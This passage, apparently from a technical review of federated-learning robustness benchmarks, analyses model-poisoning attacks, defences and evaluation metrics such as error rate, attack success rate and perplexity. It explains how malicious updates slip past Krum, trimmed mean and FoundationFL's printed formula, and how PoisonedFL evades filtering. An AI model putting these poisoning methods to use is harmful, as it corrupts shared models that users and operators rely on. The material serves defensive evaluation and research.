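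To estimate roughly how large this effect can be, suppose there are 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, and the honest clients' values are independent and normally distributed around their average, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters.

1. Krum scores each update by its 78 nearest neighbours. Two honest updates are about $2d\sigma^2$ apart in squared distance, so an honest update scores about $156\,d\sigma^2$.
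2. A malicious update has 19 near-copies at almost no distance, so only 59 honest updates add to its score.
3. If it lies $\gamma\sigma$ from the honest average in every parameter, it scores $59(1+\gamma^2)\,d\sigma^2$. Krum prefers it as long as $\gamma$ is below 1.28.

Krum then uses the malicious update unchanged. The table compares the calculated shifts with error rates that Fang, Cao and colleagues measured on MNIST with logistic regression. In their test, the attacker saw only the malicious clients' data and models.

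| | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated shift, Krum attack | 1.28σ | 0.36σ | 0.32σ |
| Calculated shift, Trim attack | 0 | 0.42σ | 0.32σ |
| Measured error, no attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Measured error, Krum attack | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Measured error, Trim attack | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A paper that tests a Krum-like defence with only the Trim attack has therefore hardly tested it.

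Min-Max and Min-Sum avoid this problem because they don't depend on a particular rule. Under the same assumptions, Min-Max can place a malicious update about one standard deviation from the honest average in every parameter. That moves the plain mean by 0.20σ, but the trimmed mean by 0.31σ and the median by 0.32σ. The robust rules do worse here because the malicious values fall within the normal range. The trimmed mean keeps many of them and discards honest values at the other end.

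Real updates aren't distributed so neatly. On MNIST, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues found the opposite order under the Min-Max attack, where FedAvg had an error rate of 0.90 and trimmed mean had 0.19.

### The same attack on different data

Label flipping replaces label $y$ with $M - y - 1$, where $M$ is the number of classes and the numbering starts at 0. The result depends on the order in which somebody happened to number the classes. With the standard numbering, the formula makes these swaps:

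| Dataset | Labels that change places |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 and 9, 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt and ankle boot, trouser and bag, pullover and sneaker, dress and shirt, coat and sandal |
| HAR | walking and lying, walking upstairs and standing, walking downstairs and sitting |
| CIFAR-10 | aeroplane and truck, car and ship, bird and horse, cat and frog, deer and dog |

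Every swap in HAR exchanges a moving activity for a still one, and the two are easy to tell apart from motion-sensor data. If the dataset had listed the activities in the order standing, walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, lying and sitting, the same formula would have swapped standing with sitting and walking upstairs with walking downstairs. The activities in those pairs are much more alike, so the malicious clients would have sent different updates under the same attack name.

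Neither Fang team tested text, so the only guide for Shakespeare is the formula, which would swap characters according to their position in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary were just the 26 lower-case letters in alphabetical order, "e" would become "v" and "t" would become "g". With a space added at the front, "e" would become "u" instead.

The researcher also has to decide whether to change only the character to be predicted or the whole text. Changing only the target character teaches the model wrong continuations of normal English, while changing the whole text gives the malicious client consistent text in a simple cipher, which is a different kind of poisoning.

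"Gaussian attack" can mean different attacks in different papers, even on the same dataset. Fang, Cao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the honest clients' values for each parameter and draw from it, so the malicious values resemble honest ones. They included this attack to show that random values have little effect on robust aggregation rules. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues draw every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 200, regardless of the model.

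Noise with a variance of 200 has a standard deviation of about 14. When 20 of 100 clients send such noise, averaging leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 200}/100$, or 0.63, in each parameter. When six of HAR's 30 clients send it, averaging leaves 1.15, nearly twice as much, although 20% of clients are malicious in both cases. The server's learning rate then scales both values. The noise's relative size also depends on the honest updates. An honest client that takes about 13 gradient steps per round on Shakespeare will usually send a larger update than it would after one step, so the same noise is smaller by comparison.

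The amount of noise doesn't fully explain the results either. With all 100 MNIST clients taking part, the attack gave FedAvg an error rate of 0.90. When the server sampled 30 clients per round, the average noise was larger, at about 1.15, but the error rate was only 0.12. The published tables don't include the spread across repeated runs. The noise may be close to the level at which training collapses, so that small differences decide the outcome.

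### How strong to make the attacker

The usual malicious share of 20% means 20 of 100 clients on the image datasets but only six of 30 on HAR, where each client changes the share by 3.3 percentage points. On Shakespeare, it means 143 of 715 roles. If the server samples 100 roles per round, an average of 20 will be malicious, but the number varies, so a trimmed mean would have to discard about 29 values at each end to cover 99% of rounds.

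Papers may also count the share of malicious clients differently. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) adds fake clients equal to 20% of the number of genuine ones. With 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, 17% of all clients are malicious.

The second choice is what the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest update before choosing what to send. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues assume full knowledge and suggest that an attacker might gain it by eavesdropping on the connection to the server. Fang, Cao and colleagues think this assumption has limited practical relevance, but use it to estimate the worst case.

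With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the malicious clients' data and models. To mount the Trim attack, the attacker trains these models honestly, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their values, and sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. On MNIST with logistic regression, this raised the trimmed mean's error rate to 0.23, compared with 0.52 under full knowledge.

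An attacker with partial knowledge learns more when it controls more clients. In a test with a neural network on MNIST, attackers correctly guessed the direction of honest training for 76% of parameters with 20 malicious clients, and for 72% with ten. The six malicious clients in HAR would probably do a little worse, so attackers that control the same share of clients on different datasets are probably not quite equally strong.

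Malicious clients in these simulations usually attack whenever the server selects them. Fang, Cao and colleagues found that the median rule's error rate was lower when these clients attacked in only some rounds.

### The test under production conditions

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that such attackers are far too strong to be realistic in large deployments. Their example was Google's keyboard app, with about a billion installations. Controlling 20% of them would take 200 million phones, which would cost $5 billion at the paper's price of about $25 each.

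By one estimate, an attacker who has to break into devices could control at most about 0.01% of clients, and one who only corrupts data could control at most about 0.1%. A benchmark with 100 clients cannot represent either share, since a single malicious client is 1% of the total.

The simulations used CIFAR-10, a purchase dataset and FEMNIST handwriting, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a sample of 50 includes one of them in only about one round in 200, compared with practically every round if 20% are malicious.

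With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 0.13 to 0.15 when 0.1% of clients had corrupted data, and to 0.17 when 0.01% sent manipulated updates. With robust rules, the increase was at most about one percentage point on all three datasets. These rules included norm bounding, which takes little compute and shortens any update above a set length. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that such simple defences are enough for production systems.

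The case for plain averaging is weaker than the case for robust rules. On the purchase dataset, manipulated updates raised the error rate from 0.15 to 0.24. On FEMNIST, the increase is given as ten percentage points in the paper's introduction but about two in its results section.

The score was the best accuracy reached in any round, which also favoured averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a single selected malicious client can stop an averaged model from learning further. If that happens in round 500, the score still reflects the best model from before then. A real server would benefit from that earlier model only if it detected the failure and went back to a saved copy.

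Later tests also used many clients, but with a larger malicious share. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues simulated a "production" system with 1,000 clients, 20% of them still malicious, and had the server sample 30% of the clients per round. The trimmed mean's error rate under the Trim attack was 0.27, the same as with 100 clients.

Xie, Fang and Gong varied the proportion of clients sampled per round from 1% to 100% and found almost no effect on the attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found the same, except for attacks on plain averaging. The reassuring 2022 results therefore seem to depend mainly on the very small share of malicious clients.

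Xie, Fang and Gong also proposed PoisonedFL, an attack that needs no knowledge of honest updates. The fake clients choose a random direction once and push the model that way in every round, adjusting the size of their updates so that the server doesn't filter all of them out. On CIFAR-10, the final error rate with norm bounding was at least 0.88 for each of six random directions, so norm bounding is not enough when 17% of clients are malicious.

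Whether that share is realistic depends on how easily an attacker can register fake clients, which costs much less than breaking into phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators of production systems can prevent fake registrations. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that strengthened versions of older attacks also get past eight defences, in both cross-silo and cross-device training.

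PoisonedFL's success also exposes a weakness in the older attacks, which choose their direction separately in each round, so one round can undo the damage of another. In an MNIST run with trimmed mean, the Trim attack reversed about 10% of its directions per round during the first 1,000 rounds, and the error rate was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, it reversed more than 40% per round, and the model recovered.

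An attack can therefore look stronger simply because training stopped earlier. This matters when comparing HAR and CIFAR-10, which usually get 1,000 rounds, with Fashion-MNIST, which gets 3,000.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A new defence needs a test against an attacker who knows how it works. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues include two attacks that they call adaptive. One adds small changes to honest updates, and the other plants a trigger and adjusts how much it enlarges the update. Both come from a 2019 paper, six years before FoundationFL, so neither targets the copied updates that FoundationFL introduced.

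They assume the attacker can't see these copies because the server makes them. But they also assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update, which together determine what the server copies. Such an attacker could calculate the copies in advance, or try to craft an update that the server will copy. None of the twelve attacks in the paper tries this.

Fooling the server would be easy if it followed the printed formula, which selects the update farthest from the extremes. Under the Gaussian attack with variance 200, the extremes for each parameter are about +26 and −26. Honest values are close to zero, so over two parameters an honest update's squared distance from the upper extreme is about 26² + 26² = 1,352. A malicious update with values of +14 and −14 is 12 and 40 away, so its squared distance is 144 + 1,600 = 1,744. Each update's distance from the lower extreme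 is the same. Over thousands of parameters, the malicious update would get the higher score, and the server would copy it.

The published results don't fit this. When the server used only the selected update, the error rate under the Gaussian attack was 0.08, the same as without an attack. The code may therefore select the update with the lowest score, which would fit the paper's remark that a high score is a sign of malice. Anyone implementing FoundationFL should test both versions against the Gaussian attack rather than rely on the printed formula.

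### What the defender is told

Benchmarks usually give the defender an advantage too, by assuming it knows the true number of malicious clients, $f$. Fang, Cao and colleagues did this deliberately, to show that their attacks work even when the server knows more than it realistically would.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed what happens when the server uses an estimate, $\hat f$, instead. If $\hat f$ is too low, there are cases in which training diverges completely. If it is equal to $f$ or higher, the smallest worst-case error that any rule can guarantee is proportional to

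$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}\,G^2$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $G^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the fraction is 0.33 for a correct estimate, 0.60 for an estimate of 30 and 1.0 for an estimate of 40.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, trimmed-mean aggregation and malicious clients that send random noise. They split the data among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, with α = 0.1 for very uneven data and α = 10 for similar data across clients. The table shows error rates computed from their accuracies.

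| Values discarded at each end | 4 malicious, α = 0.1 | 4 malicious, α = 10 | None malicious, α = 0.1 | None malicious, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

When clients are similar, overestimating the number of malicious clients is clearly better than underestimating it. An estimate that is one too low raises the error rate from 0.24 to 0.74, while one that is three too high raises it only to 0.26. But overestimating can do substantial harm when clients are very uneven. Preparing for seven malicious clients when there are none raises the error rate from 0.34 to 0.57, because the trimmed mean discards honest values that are needed for an accurate model.

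Chen and colleagues tested only random noise, where a single value that escapes trimming can do great harm. A low estimate would probably do less harm under Min-Max, whose values stay close to those of honest clients.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues tested FoundationFL on MNIST with a trimmed mean that discarded 30 values at each end, although only 10 or 20 clients were malicious. The error rate stayed between 0.05 and 0.07. They also had the server estimate the number of malicious clients by sorting updates into two clusters and treating the smaller one as malicious, which gave error rates of up to 0.08. They did not report the same tests for the rival rules, or any test with a fixed setting that was too low.

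The other advantage is clean data on the server, which FLTrust needs. Xie, Fang and Gong gave FLTrust 100 examples for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for FEMNIST and purchases. They drew these at random from the training data, so the server's sample matched the clients' data overall. When Fang, Cao and colleagues tested defences that reject updates for harming the model's performance on clean data, they took the server's 100 examples from the test set. This is a larger advantage, and an unfair one, because the defences are then scored on the same test set.

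This advantage is more realistic for some datasets than for others. An employee could write 100 digits in a few minutes. For HAR, 100 overlapping windows amount to little more than two minutes of recording, but they would need to come from several people, since people move differently. For Shakespeare, a simulated server can take some lines from the plays. But the dataset stands in for a keyboard app, where the equivalent text would be users' private messages, and messages typed by employees may differ from those. A fair test on Shakespeare would therefore give the server text from another source, such as a different playwright.

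## Measuring the outcome: error rate, attack success rate and perplexity

After training, the researcher runs the global model on the test examples and summarizes thousands of answers in one or two numbers. A reader can see only the failures that those numbers reflect, and two scores with the same name, such as "perplexity on Shakespeare", may measure different things.

### Error rate

For $N$ test examples with correct labels $y_i$ and model answers $\hat y_i$, the error rate is

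$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It runs from 0 to 1, and accuracy is $1 - E$. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.05 means 500 mistakes. On HAR, with about 2,570 test records, it means about 129.

A model that picks one of $M$ classes at random has an expected error rate of $1 - 1/M$. This is 0.90 for the three image datasets, about 0.83 for HAR's six activities and 0.99 for a purchase dataset with 100 classes. An error rate of 0.83 is therefore no better than chance on HAR, but on the purchase dataset it means the model is right 17 times as often as random guessing.

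Collapsed models often give every input the same label instead of guessing at random. Their error rate is then one minus that label's share of the test set. Fashion-MNIST has 1,000 test images per class, so the error rate is 0.90 whichever label the model predicts. MNIST has 892 test images of a 5 and 1,135 of a 1, so always predicting 5 gives an error rate of 0.91, and always predicting 1 gives 0.89. This probably explains why the worst runs of Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues have error rates of 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST but 0.90 or 0.91 on MNIST. HAR's classes are also unequal, and if one activity makes up 19% of the test records, always predicting it gives an error rate of 0.81, slightly better than chance.

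Error rates can also go above chance. A model that had perfectly learned the label-flipping attack's swaps would classify every 0 as a 9 and every 9 as a 0, and would have an error rate of 1.00 on MNIST. Most failed runs in published tables end near chance instead. If two defences both reach an error rate of 0.90, that metric can't show which is better.

### Attack success rate

A targeted attack has a chosen label, $t$, and a set of targeted examples, $T$. If $x'$ is example $x$ with the attacker's trigger added, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer, the attack success rate is

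$$A = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = t]$$

The attack success rate also runs from 0 to 1, and a defender wants it low. $T$ should exclude examples that already belong to class $t$. Otherwise, even a perfect model would score 0.10 on ten balanced classes. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues report rates as low as 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST, so they evidently excluded such examples.

The HAR results under the Scaling attack show how far error rate and attack success rate can diverge. In the comparison method "Gaussian + trimmed mean", the server draws random updates from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' values and adds them before trimming.

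| Rule on HAR | Error, no attack | Error, Scaling | Attack success, Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GAS + trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| GAS + median | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian + trimmed mean | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| FoundationFL + median | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With FedAvg, the attack leaves the error rate at 0.05, but the model gives the attacker's label to 91% of the targeted records. If the researcher adds the trigger to all of the roughly 2,140 test records from the five other activities, the model gives about 1,950 of them the attacker's label, while it still makes about 129 mistakes on the ordinary test. Judged by error rate alone, trimmed mean, median and both GAS versions would tie at 0.07, although the attack succeeds against the GAS versions and fails against the other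 two.

Attack success rate alone would be just as misleading. Gaussian + trimmed mean has the lowest rate in the table, 0.01, but its model gets most ordinary records wrong.

A model that never learned the trigger can also have a very high attack success rate. On Fashion-MNIST under Scaling, Gaussian + trimmed mean has an error rate of 0.90 and an attack success rate of 1.00. A model that gives every image the attacker's label, with or without a trigger, would produce these values.

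FedAvg's result on MNIST, an error rate of 0.64 and an attack success rate of 0.70, may be a milder case. If the model gave the attacker's label to 70% of all images, triggered or not, and kept its clean error of 0.05 on the rest, its error rate would be about 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645, very close to the reported 0.64. The same attack may therefore have planted a working trigger in the HAR model but pushed the MNIST model towards a single label. A researcher can check this by measuring how often the model gives label $t$ to the same examples without the trigger. If that rate is also 0.70, the trigger has no effect.

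### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which may be a character, a word or a piece of a word. Perplexity depends on the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average log-loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is $e^{L}$. With natural logarithms, the unit of $L$ is the nat.

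Suppose a model reads a passage and gives the next four correct characters probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1.

1. The four losses are 0.693, 0.223, 1.386 and 2.303 nats.
2. Their average is 1.151.
3. The perplexity is $e^{1.151}$, or about 3.16.

A perplexity of 3.16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely characters. A perfect model gives every correct token a probability of 1 and has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

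A model that spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens has a perplexity of $V$. For the 90-character vocabulary that Zhang and Hu used on Shakespeare, this chance level is 90, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of 4.50 nats. A model can score better without using the preceding text by predicting each character according to its overall frequency. For example, if four characters make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of a text, uniform guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and guessing by frequency gives 3.36. The frequency-based chance level, which takes seconds to calculate from the training text, is more useful because a poisoned model may retain only the character frequencies and still score well below 90.

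Perplexity has no upper limit, so a model that is confidently wrong can score far worse than one that gives every character equal probability. If a model typically gives the correct character a probability of 1/1,000, its perplexity is about 1,000, regardless of vocabulary size.

One such run can therefore dominate an average. Suppose five runs have perplexities of 3.7, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 400. Their mean is 83, which wrongly suggests that the defence failed every time. Averaging the five log-losses and then exponentiating gives 9.6, and the median is 3.8. All three are legitimate summaries, so a paper has to state which it used. A failed run on MNIST can't distort a mean this much, because its error rate stops near 0.90. Four runs at 0.05 and one at 0.90 average 0.22.

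### Accuracy on the same text

Xu and colleagues, like Zhang and Hu, use next-character accuracy for Shakespeare, which is the share of characters for which the model's top guess is right. It is bounded and easy to explain, but it doesn't account for how much probability the model gave that guess.

Suppose a model's top guess is right for 65% of characters, and the model gives each of those characters a probability of 0.8. For the other 35%, it gives the correct character a probability of 0.1. The average loss is 0.65 × 0.223 + 0.35 × 2.303 = 0.951, and the perplexity is 2.6. An attack then lowers the probability in the second group from 0.1 to 0.01. The top guesses don't change, so accuracy stays at 65%, but the perplexity rises to 5.8.

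Whether this is serious damage depends on what the model is for. A keyboard that displays one suggestion would behave as before, but a system that samples text from the model or ranks several candidate words would get worse.

Always predicting a space is a better baseline for accuracy on Shakespeare than random guessing. Picking one of 90 characters at random is right 1.1% of the time, but about 15% of the characters in a play are spaces. In one of the worst results reported by Xu and colleagues, FedAvg's accuracy falls from 63.74% to 24.24% under ByzMean, an attack in which some malicious clients choose their updates to pull the average of all updates to a value set by the other malicious clients. The lower figure is 22 times the accuracy of random guessing but less than twice that of always predicting a space.

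Accuracy and perplexity can't be converted into each other, since many different sets of probabilities produce the same accuracy. A benchmark on text should record both. The model already calculates the probabilities, so adding perplexity takes little extra computation.

### What "perplexity on Shakespeare" can mean

Wizwand.com lists a Shakespeare perplexity of 3.721 for AdaBFL, the defence of Tang and colleagues, and 4.181 for GAS, the gradient-splitting method of Liu and colleagues. These correspond to log-losses of 1.314 and 1.431 nats per token. The AdaBFL model assigned the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 0.27, and the GAS model about 0.24.

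The listings don't specify the token unit, but perplexities this low make sense for characters and hardly for words. The unit affects how large the gap looks. If a word and the space after it take six characters on average, the same two models have per-word perplexities of about 3.721⁶ = 2,650 and 4.181⁶ = 5,340. The perplexity of GAS is then 101% higher per word, compared with 12% higher per character.

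Both listings label the MNIST and Petimage rows "No Attack", but not the Shakespeare row. The Shakespeare figures could therefore be clean scores, scores under one attack or the best of several. If they are clean scores, they show that AdaBFL trains a slightly better language model, but not how well it resists poisoning.

Despite its name, Wizwand's *byzantine robust federated learning* leaderboard ranks MNIST results by error rate without an attack. FedAvg, the undefended baseline, ranks first.

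Work on transformers, the type of network behind current large language models, reports results on a very different scale. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that looks for malicious clients using a small subset of each update, the parameters of the model's normalisation layers. One of its three tasks uses Tiny Shakespeare, a single file of text from the plays. In this task, 15% of the tokens are hidden, and a model built like BERT, an earlier language model, predicts each one from the text on both sides. The tokens are whole words and pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The malicious clients leave the text unchanged and replace every answer they train on with a random token.

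With trimmed mean and non-IID data, the perplexity was 691 with no malicious clients and 1,033 with 40% of clients malicious. These figures can't be compared with 3.721 because the kind of token, the prediction task and the version of the text are all different, and the 200 clients hold stretches of the file instead of speaking roles. Li and colleagues warn that the figures are specific to the masked-token setting.

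The clean model in these experiments was also weak. With IID data, trimmed mean and no attack, its predictions had an average entropy of 6.28 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 530 equally likely tokens. It may have learned little more than which words are common, in which case an attack could do less damage.

Another problem with the increase from 691 to 1,033 is that the two scores come from different rules. Li and colleagues set the trimming to match the true share of malicious clients, so with no malicious clients the trimmed mean discards nothing and becomes a plain average. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates, also keeps everything in that case and has the same perplexity of 691. With 40% malicious clients, the trimmed mean discards the eight highest and eight lowest of the 20 sampled values and averages the remaining four, assuming the trim fraction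 applies to each end as usual.

The median indicates how much this matters, because it relies on the middle of the distribution in both cases. Its perplexity rose only from 950 to 1,047 (6.86 to 6.95 nats). Much of the trimmed mean's apparent damage may therefore come from discarding most of the honest updates. A clean run with the trim fraction fixed at 0.4 would show whether this is so.

Padding causes a less obvious difference between papers. When a passage is shorter than the model's input, software fills the remaining positions with a dummy token that is trivial to predict. Suppose the loss on real characters is 1.314 nats and a fifth of the positions are padding with almost no loss. Including the padding lowers the average loss to 1.051 and the perplexity from 3.72 to 2.86, a larger drop than the gap between AdaBFL and GAS.

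### Which round to report

A training run produces a global model after every round, and the choice of which one to report can change the result from a failure to a success. Suppose a researcher tests the model six times during an attack and finds error rates of 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90. The last is 0.90, the lowest is 0.08, and the average is 0.375.

The average is useful in theory because many convergence proofs, including the guarantee of Li and colleagues, bound the expected result for a round picked at random. *Adaptive Federated Optimization Across Smooth and Nonsmooth Regimes* (2026) plots both a uniform-random metric and the last-round result for each training method, which shows where the two differ.

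Papers on poisoning often report results from the best training round. Xu and colleagues average the best test accuracy from each of three runs, and Li and colleagues use the saved model with the lowest test loss. Choosing the best round hides late collapses, as in the tests of Shejwalkar and colleagues. It also favours methods with erratic scores, because their highest score tends to be well above their typical one. On Shakespeare, LASA, the defence of Xu and colleagues, reaches 65.08% accuracy with no attack and higher accuracy under five of the eight attacks, up to 66.32%. Attacks seldom improve a model, so choosing the best round may have produced part of this pattern, along with ordinary variation between runs.

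A real server would also need clean labelled data to find the best round, the same advantage that FLTrust has. The last round is the safer default. If scores fluctuate a lot, the average over the last 20 or so rounds is steadier, provided the researcher chooses the number of rounds beforehand.

### Validation data and test data

A researcher who selects a round or tunes a defence's settings should do so on validation data and report the score on separate test data. Li and colleagues use the same text for both. This is the final 10% of the file for Tiny Shakespeare and the official validation set for WikiText, although they label the result "test perplexity" in their tables. Splitting the final 10% of the Shakespeare file in two would have avoided the overlap for that dataset.

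Labels in secondary sources are little help here. Wizwand marks its CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Shakespeare entries "val", but the standard downloads of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have no validation set, so "val" there could mean the test set or images held back from training.

### Averages over clients, classes and attacks

On Shakespeare, a few roles hold much of the text, so the overall result depends on whether each character of text or each client counts equally. For example, a leading role might have 9,000 test characters and an average loss of 1.2 nats, while a minor role has 1,000 characters and an average loss of 2.5 nats.

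| How the two clients are combined | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Average the loss over all characters, then take the exponential | 3.8 |
| Average the two clients' losses, then take the exponential | 6.4 |
| Average the two clients' perplexities | 7.8 |

The first figure measures the model's performance on the text as a whole, while the other two weight every client equally, whether its role is minor or leading. An attack that mainly harms small clients would hardly change the first figure.

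On HAR, the 30 people have similar amounts of data, so the two kinds of average nearly agree. It is still useful to report a separate error rate for each person. If an attack made the model misclassify every example from one person, and its error rate on the other 29 was 0.02, the overall error rate would be about 0.05, the same as FedAvg's without an attack.

Classes can hide damage in the same way. Under Scaling on MNIST, the trimmed mean's error rate rises from 0.06 to 0.13. This could mean seven more mistakes per hundred images of every digit, or 70 more per hundred images of one digit. The second is plausible under a label-skew split, where a defence that rejects a handful of unusual clients may reject most of the examples of their digit. An error rate for each class shows which has happened:

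$$E_c = \frac{\text{wrong answers on examples of class } c}{\text{examples of class } c}$$

For datasets with unequal classes, the plain average of these rates also prevents a common class from drowning out a rare one.

Averages over attacks need even more care. Xu and colleagues report one for each defence. FedAvg's average accuracy on MNIST is 56.36%, but four of its eight results are above 94% and the other four are below 33%. An attacker chooses the attack, so the worst result is a better measure of security than the average.

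Recalculating such averages can also change a comparison. For SignGuard, a rival defence, the printed average on Shakespeare is 61.97%, but the eight accuracies in its row average 63.48%. LASA's printed average of 65.16% matches its row, so its lead over SignGuard is 1.7 percentage points, about half the gap between the printed averages.

### Runs that fail

In some runs under attack, the parameters grow too large for the software to represent, and it stores "not a number" (NaN) in their place. When NumPy, a widely used numerical library, searches a row of NaNs for the largest value, it returns the first position, so a broken MNIST model would assign every image to class 0. Its error rate would be 0.90, and if 0 were also the attacker's label, its attack success rate would be 1.00. Checking the parameters for NaNs before testing prevents such a run from being counted as a successful targeted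 attack.

The perplexity of a broken model is NaN or infinite, and so is any mean that includes it. Researchers may be tempted to drop the run, which can reverse the conclusion. If five runs have error rates of 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.90, the mean is 0.23 with the failed run and 0.06 without it. The median and the number of failures together show that the defence works four times out of five, which neither mean shows.

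A single bad run can distort a published mean, and the standard deviation may not reveal it. In Li and colleagues' test on Tiny Shakespeare with IID data and 40% malicious clients, FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, shortens long ones and adds noise, has a mean perplexity of 819 and a standard deviation of 158 over three runs. Two runs at about 728 and one at about 1,001 would produce these figures, and 728 would nearly tie with Multi-Krum's 726, the best result among the older defences. Three evenly spaced runs at about 661, 819 and 976 would fit equally well. Printing all three results would distinguish these cases and take hardly more space than a mean and standard deviation.

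Comparing a defence with one that failed also inflates claims of improvement. Zhang and Hu report that their method raises accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by up to 67.34 percentage points with 20% malicious clients. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the accuracy of the method they compared it with must have been below 33%. If that comparison model is stuck at 10%, any defence that reaches 80% is an improvement of 70 points. A comparison with the best rival that still worked is more informative.

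## Comparing damage across datasets: a worked example

Under the Trim attack, the error rate of trimmed mean rises from 0.06 to 0.27 on MNIST and from 0.21 to 0.47 on Fashion-MNIST. The absolute increase is larger on Fashion-MNIST (0.26 versus 0.21), but the error rate grows by a larger factor on MNIST (4.5 versus about 2.2). Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues measured these error rates while testing FoundationFL, and also tested HAR, CIFAR-10, and their purchase and face datasets. In every case, 20% of clients were malicious.

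### Three measures of damage

Let $E_0$ be the clean error, $E_1$ the error rate under attack and $E_c$ the chance level. Three simple measures of damage are

$$\text{difference} = E_1 - E_0 \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{E_1}{E_0} \qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{E_1 - E_0}{E_c - E_0}$$

For trimmed mean on MNIST, the difference is 0.27 − 0.06 = 0.21, the ratio is 0.27/0.06 = 4.5, and the share lost is 0.21/(0.90 − 0.06) = 0.25.

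| Dataset | Clean error | Error under Trim | Chance level | Difference | Ratio | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| HAR | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 0.83 |
| Purchases | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| Faces | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.89 |

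Among MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HAR, Fashion-MNIST has the most damage by difference and share lost, but the least by ratio. CIFAR-10 has far more damage than any of the three by difference and share lost, but its ratio is lower than those of MNIST and HAR.

The difference shows how many more mistakes users will see, which on MNIST is 21 per 100 images. It is the natural measure when every mistake does about the same harm.

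The ratio measures how much the number of mistakes grows. A company that pays staff to correct misread digits would need 4.5 times as many staff. But the ratio depends heavily on how good the clean model was. Wizwand lists a clean error of 1% on MNIST for AdaBFL, the defence of Tang and colleagues. If an attack added the same 21 mistakes per 100 images to that model, the ratio would be 22, and the defence would look much worse only because the clean model was better.

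The ratio also depends on whether it uses errors or accuracies. Trimmed mean keeps 78% of its clean accuracy on MNIST (0.73/0.94), 80% on HAR, 67% on Fashion-MNIST and 28% on CIFAR-10. MNIST therefore has the second least damage of the four when the ratio uses accuracies, but the most when it uses errors. The difference and the share lost are the same whether they are calculated from errors or accuracies.

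The share lost is the fraction of the model's advantage over guessing that the attack destroys. In the face dataset, the model decides whether a person is smiling, so guessing is right about half the time. With trimmed mean, the model is right 69% of the time without an attack and 52% with one. The attack destroys nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing, yet the difference in accuracy is only 0.17, the smallest in the table.

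Fashion-MNIST and the purchase dataset happen to have identical error rates, so the difference and ratio are also the same for both. The share lost differs because random guessing gives a higher error rate with the purchase dataset's 100 classes than with Fashion-MNIST's ten.

The share lost can also exceed 1. On faces, the Min-Max attack raises the error rate of trimmed mean to 0.56, which is worse than random guessing (0.5) and gives a share lost of 1.3.

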